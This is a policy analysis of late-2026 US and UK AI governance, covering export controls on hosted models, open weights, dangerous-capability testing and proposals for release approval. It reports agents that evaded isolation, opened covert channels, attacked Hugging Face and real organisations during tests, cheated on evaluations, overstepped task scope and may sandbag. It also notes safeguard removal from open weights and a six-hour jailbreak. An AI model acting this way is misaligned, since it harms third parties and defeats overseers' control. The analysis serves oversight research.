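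The other reply, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some of the model's answers might be controlled technology. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools, so they might cover an answer explaining how to build one. The user has plainly received that answer. This would support an order against giving foreigners certain kinds of hacking help, but Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model, including its help with recipes and tax returns. To defend that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which depends on the disputed facts.

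The provisions that Lutnick cited also fit a worldwide ban poorly. One concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether Commerce had consulted and given public notice, as the statute requires before such controls. Sanctions law covers some cloud services but excludes "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable's output is excluded as such.

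The government therefore had a reasonable case for restricting who could handle the weights, but a weak one for restricting ordinary users. Yet restricting who could handle the weights was also the most self-defeating part of the policy because, as Rozenshtein notes, it could bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that rent significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a departure from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing. The rule shows BIS taking a broader view of its powers, but it does not settle whether those powers cover hosted models, because BIS can attach conditions to a chip when it leaves the country, and with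 a hosted model nothing leaves. The same rule removed an entry for model weights from the export control list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration had created that entry, and the Trump administration had said since May 2025 that it would drop it. An official who wanted to stop a company sending weights abroad would now probably have to write another letter.

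### What the order cost allies

American allies were less concerned with the legal argument than with the discovery that Washington could switch off a product they used. CEPA, a transatlantic affairs think tank, collected several reactions. A European Commission spokesperson said the case underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament and former Meta employee, argued that Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government might remove overnight. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

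At the G7 summit in France that month, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest American models. This would be better for allies than a blanket ban, but they would still depend on access that Washington could withdraw at any time, which was their original complaint.

A nationality rule may not stop the people it is aimed at. Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China, yet the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A spy can get around a nationality rule by borrowing an American's account or setting up an American company. An honest foreigner, such as a Canadian programmer at a legal software firm, has no reason to do either, so the rule would exclude honest users more reliably than spies.

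There is a stronger case for a narrower rule. Governments have long refused to sell weapons to particular countries and companies. These refusals don't always stop buyers from getting the weapons, but they make it slower and riskier. A ban on access by named military and intelligence bodies would have matched the provision Lutnick cited, and Anthropic could have obeyed it without cutting off everyone else.

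### Why open weights are a separate problem

The steps Anthropic took in June, from switching Fable off to adding a new classifier, were possible only because the company itself ran the model. If it had published the weights, it could not have taken these steps on copies people had already downloaded.

Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the classifiers, because they are separate programs. Removing the model's trained refusals takes slightly more work, but the user can do it by training the model further on examples of compliant answers. Checking the nationality of the person who downloads the weights would achieve very little, since that person can pass the file to anyone.

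Export law does little to restrict weights once they are public, because it exempts widely disseminated software. A government that wanted to restrict open weights would have to act before publication. In the United States, it would face a free-speech challenge, since the exemption exists partly to protect access to information. The restriction would also bind only developers within the government's jurisdiction. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

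### How long a restriction can protect anyone

Open models also limit how long restricting a closed model can help. Suppose a restricted model can find a certain kind of software flaw. Defenders have until an open model can do the same to repair the important flaws. If the repairs take longer, attackers will be able to use the open model to find those that remain.

The head start would end if just one company that caught up with Mythos published its weights. If that happened at the early end of Anthropic's estimate of when rivals will catch up, L would be about six months, and the 18 days between the directive and its withdrawal would be about a tenth of it. Defenders also lost Mythos for most or all of those days, so the directive used up part of the head start that restricted access was supposed to create.

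L also varies by skill. It was apparently zero for the flaws in Amazon's report, since Kimi K2.7 could already find them. RUSI judges that some open models are nearing the frontier in hacking tests, while closed models keep an advantage in the deepest reasoning about exploits. It also warns that the usual claim that open models lag by some months rests on disputed data. If RUSI is right, restricting a closed model still makes sense for the hardest work, such as combining several flaws into one attack, but restricting help with simple bugs makes much less sense.

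Users can narrow the gap further with good scaffolding, and the Chinese operation of 2025 relied on custom scaffolding. Benchmarks that compare models without it may therefore overstate how much time defenders have.

### Arguments over publishing weights

Supporters of open release argue that it allows scrutiny, because anyone can study an open model without permission. Outside evaluators of closed models depend on the developer for access, and there is no agreement on how much they need. The European Union's code of practice, for instance, asks for "appropriate access" without defining it. Instead of publishing the weights, a developer could give them to selected researchers under secure conditions. This would allow deep study, but the developer would choose the researchers.

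Open models also increase competition. Small firms can build on them without paying for every query, and Rasser notes that capable Chinese models already cost less than American ones. He argues that each unpredictable interruption of access to American models pushes customers towards Chinese suppliers. These are serious objections to restricting open weights, but they mostly concern models behind the frontier. A limit on publishing only the few most capable models would leave small firms with plenty to build on.

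Independence from American suppliers has become a more persuasive argument since June. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and a group of British companies has announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model. A country with a copy of the weights can keep using them whatever the US government decides. But it still needs chips, and the November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. A country that builds on Qwen also depends on Alibaba for the next version.

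The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that it is irreversible, while a developer that withholds them can still publish later. Defenders of openness can answer that delay has lasting effects too, because customers who build on a rival's models may not return. They can also say that American restraint is futile if Chinese companies publish anyway.

The futility argument is right about models that are no more dangerous than those people can already download, but it does not justify publishing a model that is well ahead of them. A sensible rule would therefore judge each model by what its publication would add to the best open alternatives, much as the proposed jailbreak scale does. Developers could also publish in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, to give people time to assess each version. A developer could then stop before publishing the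 most capable version, but could not recall the earlier ones.

Some American legislators have proposed restricting the use of Chinese models instead. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, a House bill from February 2025, would remove DeepSeek's app from federal devices. The bill addresses the risk that officials' data will end up on servers in China. That risk comes from the hosted app, because an agency that runs downloaded weights on its own computers sends no data to the developer. The agency might still worry about slanted answers or hidden flaws in the weights, and testing could find some of these. A ban on government devices also would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model at home.

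## Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how much Fable could help an attacker, and they had no agreed measurement to settle the dispute. A capability test is supposed to provide that measurement, ideally before the model has customers who would lose access if it were restricted. The test is designed to measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do (its propensity), although several tests in 2026 accidentally revealed something about propensity too.

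### How testers run a capability test

Testers start by defining a threat precisely enough to test. An example is "someone with no training uses the model to take over a small company's network", which specifies the attacker, the target and the outcome. "The model might help hackers" is too vague because it leaves out these details. The attacker's skill matters because the result may be different for a novice than for an expert.

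Testers build tasks that stand in for the threat, since they can't have a model attack a real hospital or ask volunteers to make a real pathogen. Some hacking tests are short puzzles in which the model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Others use "cyber ranges", which are simulations of whole networks. Biology tests include written questions and, much more rarely, laboratory work.

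Next, testers try to get the model's best performance. Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards, because a real attacker might find a way around them. Testers assess the safeguards separately. One team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

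Testers also provide tools, scaffolding and a computing budget, and the size of the budget greatly affects how well a model performs. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that each tenfold increase in the computing budget produced about the same amount of further progress, with no plateau observed.

A test score is hard to interpret without a baseline. For hacking puzzles, the baseline is usually how long a human expert needs. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its puzzles and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. To measure how much a model helps people, testers compare a group that has the model with a group that has only the internet. They can also compare a new model with those already available to see what its release would add. UK AISI compared models in this way and estimated that recent open-weight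 models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so the head start that a restriction can provide has been shrinking.

The last step is to compare the result with a threshold. The threshold is best set before the test, so that nobody can change it after an unwelcome result.

### What governments test now

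The American testing body, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements.

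CAISI's testers get models before the public does, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. They can test in classified settings, bring in experts from other agencies, and test again after release. But the arrangement is voluntary, so CAISI cannot demand a model or order a developer to fix what the testers find. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". As of May, CAISI also had no permanent legal standing, so a later administration could close it more easily than an agency that Congress had created. People also disagree about whether any authority should be able to block a release.

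UK AISI likewise relies on voluntary agreements, and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that it neither approves nor bans models. A further weakness is that the companies it depends on are mostly American. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get the two companies' newest models. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to hold them back until the US had reviewed them. That month, UK AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1.

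In October, Britain's AI minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. He conceded in The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Two simulated attacks on a company

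UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Models get credit for partial progress. The steps fall into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

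Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to about 65%, so the result is consistent with a model that nearly always fails or one that usually succeeds. The lower limit is the success rate below which three or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate above which three or fewer would occur less than 2.5% of the time.

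UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time. Better evidence came from a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial controls. No model had solved it before, and the newer checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

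This imprecision would matter a lot if a law depended on the result. If the law set a threshold of 50%, testers could not confidently say whether either version was above or below it. They would need about a hundred attempts to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points.

UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to the goal. Its designers predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described tests of three OpenAI models on the range, with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two Astra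 models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Range | Model | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
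| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The last two results are much easier to interpret, since even the lowest rates that fit them are high.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

A model can act alone in a hacking test, but it cannot do physical lab work. For biology, the usual question is therefore how much a model helps a person, and answering it requires a trial with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far.

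The study included 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety classifiers were off. Participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions and no teacher. The people who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

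The main measure was completion of the three core tasks in the sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

The trial had too few successes to show whether AI helped. There were only nine, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

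Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

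The trial also helps explain why the benefit was small. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that novices would have struggled to notice. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because many laboratory skills are easier to learn from video than from text.

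The study is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts for mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. They also made the job easier than a real one in some ways, by supplying the laboratory and simplifying some tasks.

Tests done on a computer have produced very different results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet on tasks that needed no laboratory. If both results are right, a model can be very good at biology tasks done on a computer without enabling most novices to complete the laboratory work.

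Developers' own trials can provide much weaker evidence. In one trial, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection asked a small number of novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper, some with its new model Beam and some with Kimi K3, an existing model from Moonshot AI. Comparing Beam with a model that people can already use was sensible. But the report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, even though the small sample and large outlier it cites are reasons to leave that question open.

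### What a failure proves, and what a pass proves

When a model fails a test, the testers learn only that it failed with the tools, budget and number of attempts they gave it. For instance, the first version of Mythos Preview could not finish the Cooling Tower test because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so testers did not learn what it could do to industrial controls. GPT-5.5 solved five of UK AISI's six longest hacking puzzles on every attempt under a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens. When the institute lifted the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

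Attackers can also try more often than testers do. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%. If the true rate were 10%, ten failures in a row would happen about 35% of the time, yet an attacker who made fifty independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. A model that recognises a test might also hold back. For all these reasons, testers' failure to get a model to do something does not establish that the model cannot do it, and a safety case that relies on inability has to show how hard the testers tried.

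Passing a test is stronger evidence than failing one, because it shows that the model can do the task, at least in a simulation. The Last Ones simulation had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Zero Energy is more realistic, but the Astra models still had advantages that a real attacker would lack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the range had automated protection but no security staff, and that its builders had switched off some standard Windows defences for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended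 organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

UK AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, because more computing power or better scaffolding would probably improve the results. But it would be misleading about the models' success against real companies, where a security team might notice the attack during the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took.

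A model can also pass a test by cheating. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score is a poor measure of the intended skill if the model got it by exploiting a fault in the test, so someone has to read the records of what the model did, which can be very long.

### When the test itself does harm

The most serious AI accident of 2026 began while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large number of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to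 find out how the test was scored. Eastern Eye reports that when researchers removed the agents' channel, the agents found another.

The delay in noticing is as worrying as the attack. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's own account, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

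Other testers had similar accidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta also disclosed incidents with its coding model.

The UK government's AISI then had a similar incident. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had set several models a hacking challenge 122 times, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued one of the attacks.

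Ten out of 122 runs is about 8%. If every run carried that risk, a tester who made only ten runs would have had a more than 40% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The choices that made these tests more realistic also made the accidents possible. UK AISI gave its agents internet access because attackers have it, and removed filters because attackers might do the same. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. The Zero Energy tests ran without internet access.

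Testers can also simulate the outside world. In September, UK AISI put GPT-6 Astra in a simulation where it could attack software suppliers outside the scope of its task. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In OpenAI's own test, Astra had been much less likely than Sol to overstep. Both results may be correct, since the tests gave the models different opportunities to overstep, but a reader who had seen only OpenAI's result would have missed that Astra did so more often than Sol in UK AISI's simulation.

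Capability tests are still worth running, because a model that attacks strangers during a test could also do so when a customer uses it. But these incidents are a good reason to treat the tests as hazardous work, since the people the agents targeted had not agreed to take part.

### Objections to relying on these tests

One fair criticism is that there are too few qualified testers. UK AISI has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, while CAISI was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026. Many people with the right skills have worked for the companies they would be testing, which raises concerns about their independence. In spring 2026, CAISI's new director, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, held the post for four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic.

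More money would help mainly if it pays for people who design tests. Running a finished test is cheap. Twelve runs of the Zero Energy range cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 a run. But the range took five months to build, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. The next generation of tests will probably need live defenders, which will make them much more complex and expensive, according to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Governments can share some of this cost, as CAISI and UK AISI did when they evaluated Kimi K3 together.

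Trials with people also take too long to finish during early access. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days, while the biology trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months before publication. Automated tests are fast enough. UK AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Governments would have to run trials with people continually on models that are already available, and use the results to judge what a high score on a quick test means for real users, though those results would always be somewhat out of date.

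Secrecy is harder to defend. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, and the hacking benchmark under the executive order is classified. Governments have good reasons to hide the tasks, since developers could train a model on published ones and some might help an attacker. But outsiders could sensibly discount the Zero Energy result only because UK AISI disclosed its setup error and the defences it had switched off. If a classified test contained a similar error, only people with clearance could catch it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". A government could meet much of this objection by publishing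 its methods, the number of attempts and the known faults, and keeping only the tasks secret.

The last objection is that the model people use may not be the one that testers saw. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, and UK AISI concluded from them that capability can jump without a new release. Better scaffolding can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. The obvious remedy is to test again after significant changes, and CAISI's agreements already allow tests after release. This works for hosted models, but with open weights, testers would have to guess before release how users will modify the model, for example by retraining it themselves.

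Even a perfect test just before release would miss harm done during internal deployment. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while a model is still in development, and companies have more reason to deny governments access at that stage.

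## Who decides whether a model may be released

UK AISI can report that a model took over a simulated company, but it can't block the model's release. In the United States, too, the law mostly lets the developer decide whether a test result is bad enough to delay a release. The table lists five ways governments could take over part or all of that decision, from the least state power to the most.

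| Power | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Publication duty | The developer must publish its safety plans and a report on each new model | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act |
| Audit | An independent evaluator checks the developer's models or practices | Illinois SB 315, White House accord |
| Voluntary review | The government tests a model if the developer offers it | Executive Order 14409 |
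| Power to block | The developer may release without asking, but the government can stop the model after finding a danger | EU AI Act, FRONTIER Act |
| Release approval | The developer may not release the model until an authority has agreed | MONITOR Act |

The biggest difference between policies is whether developers need official approval to release a model or can release it unless officials block it. This matters a lot when the office in charge is slow or short of staff, because if officials do nothing, developers can release the model only under the second policy.

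### Publication duties and audits

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI, groups them with a newer Illinois law because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

SB 53 does not let any official hold back a model. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for instance when a developer breaks its own published safety plan. For a company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The advantage of such a law is that the state can punish a broken promise without having to judge whether the model is dangerous, but the developer decides what to promise.

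Without an audit, the public has only the developer's word that it kept its promises. Illinois' SB 315 will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows the rules that apply to it, including any it wrote itself. If those rules are lax, the company could pass every year and still release dangerous models.

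The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would bring audits into federal law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, explains that the bill's duties grow with the size of the developer. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. A developer that also has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. This would cover more of the rich laboratories with few customers that California's $500 million revenue threshold misses, but would still leave out any with almost no revenue. A new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that carry out the assessments, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

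The White House has so far relied on promises from AI companies. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external safety auditors. AP notes that the accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's SI Force, which deals with "super intelligence", had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

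A company can hire an auditor by the December 31 deadline, but it is much harder to say what the auditor should check. OpenAI's own plan for a federal law asks for third-party audits, evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports that outsiders can compare, and a "procurement gate", which would presumably tie government contracts to compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that all four depend on methods that do not yet exist. Some of these duties cannot begin until somebody develops the tests and measures. Without agreed methods, two auditors could examine the same model in different ways and reach different conclusions, and nobody could say which of them had done the job properly.

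How often the auditor is present also matters. OpenAI needed several days to establish that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so an auditor who visits once a year would be unlikely to catch such an incident as it happens. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) therefore favours independent monitors who work inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving auditors "employee-like access", according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). This would make auditors better informed but probably less detached, since they would work among the people they are supposed to check. Bank regulators have long had the same worry about examiners stationed in banks.

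### What voluntary review means in practice

The US government has no formal say over releases. Executive Order 14409 lets a developer offer a model for up to 30 days of early access. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for releasing a model. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but have kept it secret.

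Hashim and colleagues write that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. The government's recent actions support their point. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued its directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rep. Ted Lieu's office said the department had to "awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and reportedly asked both companies to withhold their newest models from British testers for a time.

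A company that has watched this happen has good reason to ask before it releases anything powerful, so the administration in effect has an informal approval system, at least for a few models. The MONITOR Act would do more than formalise this system. At present, a developer that ignores a request breaks no approval law, and the government would have to use some other power against it, such as the export rules, whose reach over hosted models is doubtful. The public also has no way of knowing which models officials have held back or why. CAISI and the intelligence agencies do the testing now, whereas MONITOR would rely on independent organisations.

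The claim is true of how the government has treated some of the most capable models since June, but not of the law. The informal system is arguably worse for developers than a licensing scheme, because it creates most of the same uncertainty without a published standard, a deadline or an obvious way to appeal.

### Stopping a model after finding a danger

The European Union already has a formal power to block general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for them. Providers don't need permission to release a model, but those with the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92), and it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). A provider that refuses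 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The FRONTIER Act would give the US Commerce Secretary a similar power that could be used more suddenly. The Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if any of these "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). As introduced, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon.

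Including internal use is important because the summer's worst accident, the Hugging Face attack, began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it would not cover the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties.

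The revenue test creates another gap. The law applies only to operators that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If "system" means a particular model, a new model would fall outside the law in its first months, when people know least about it. The drafters could fix this by counting the developer's revenue from all its models.

Anthropic's draft bill, which *Politico* published in October, would make it much harder for the government to block a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains how it would work. Covered developers would test their models and publish safety plans, and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it within 72 hours. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of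 more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. The second criticism is fair if the government's present powers are as broad as it claimed in June. Under the draft, Commerce presumably could not have switched off Fable with a letter. Whether that is a fault depends on one's view of the June directive. A judge might have asked for evidence that Fable gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

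*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the draft after the backlash. On 30 November, Amodei published a new outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the outline as combining independent safety testing with government authority to block models that officials consider unsafe. The outline also calls for risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model. This is a considerable change in six weeks, but the outline leaves open the questions on which the October draft was so restrictive, such as whether a judge must agree before the government can block a model.

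Several progressives think any such power would come too late. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligence" outright and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. A ban would avoid case-by-case decisions, but someone would still have to decide which systems it covers. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. If meeting any one criterion is enough, a literal reading might cover models that companies already sell. The Astra models broke into UK AISI's hardest simulated network, and developers use their current models for research every day.

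### Approval before release

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI models, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework that September. Congress passed neither. The Washington Post's *California Lawmaker Unveils Landmark AI Bill* describes the next large attempt to regulate advanced models, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and that became SB 1047. It would have required developers to test their models before release and keep the ability to shut them down, and it would have let the attorney general sue over "critical harm". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, although it did not require an official to approve each release. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which replaced most of these duties with requirements to publish information. He has since won a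 seat in Congress, where he wants independently verified safety standards.

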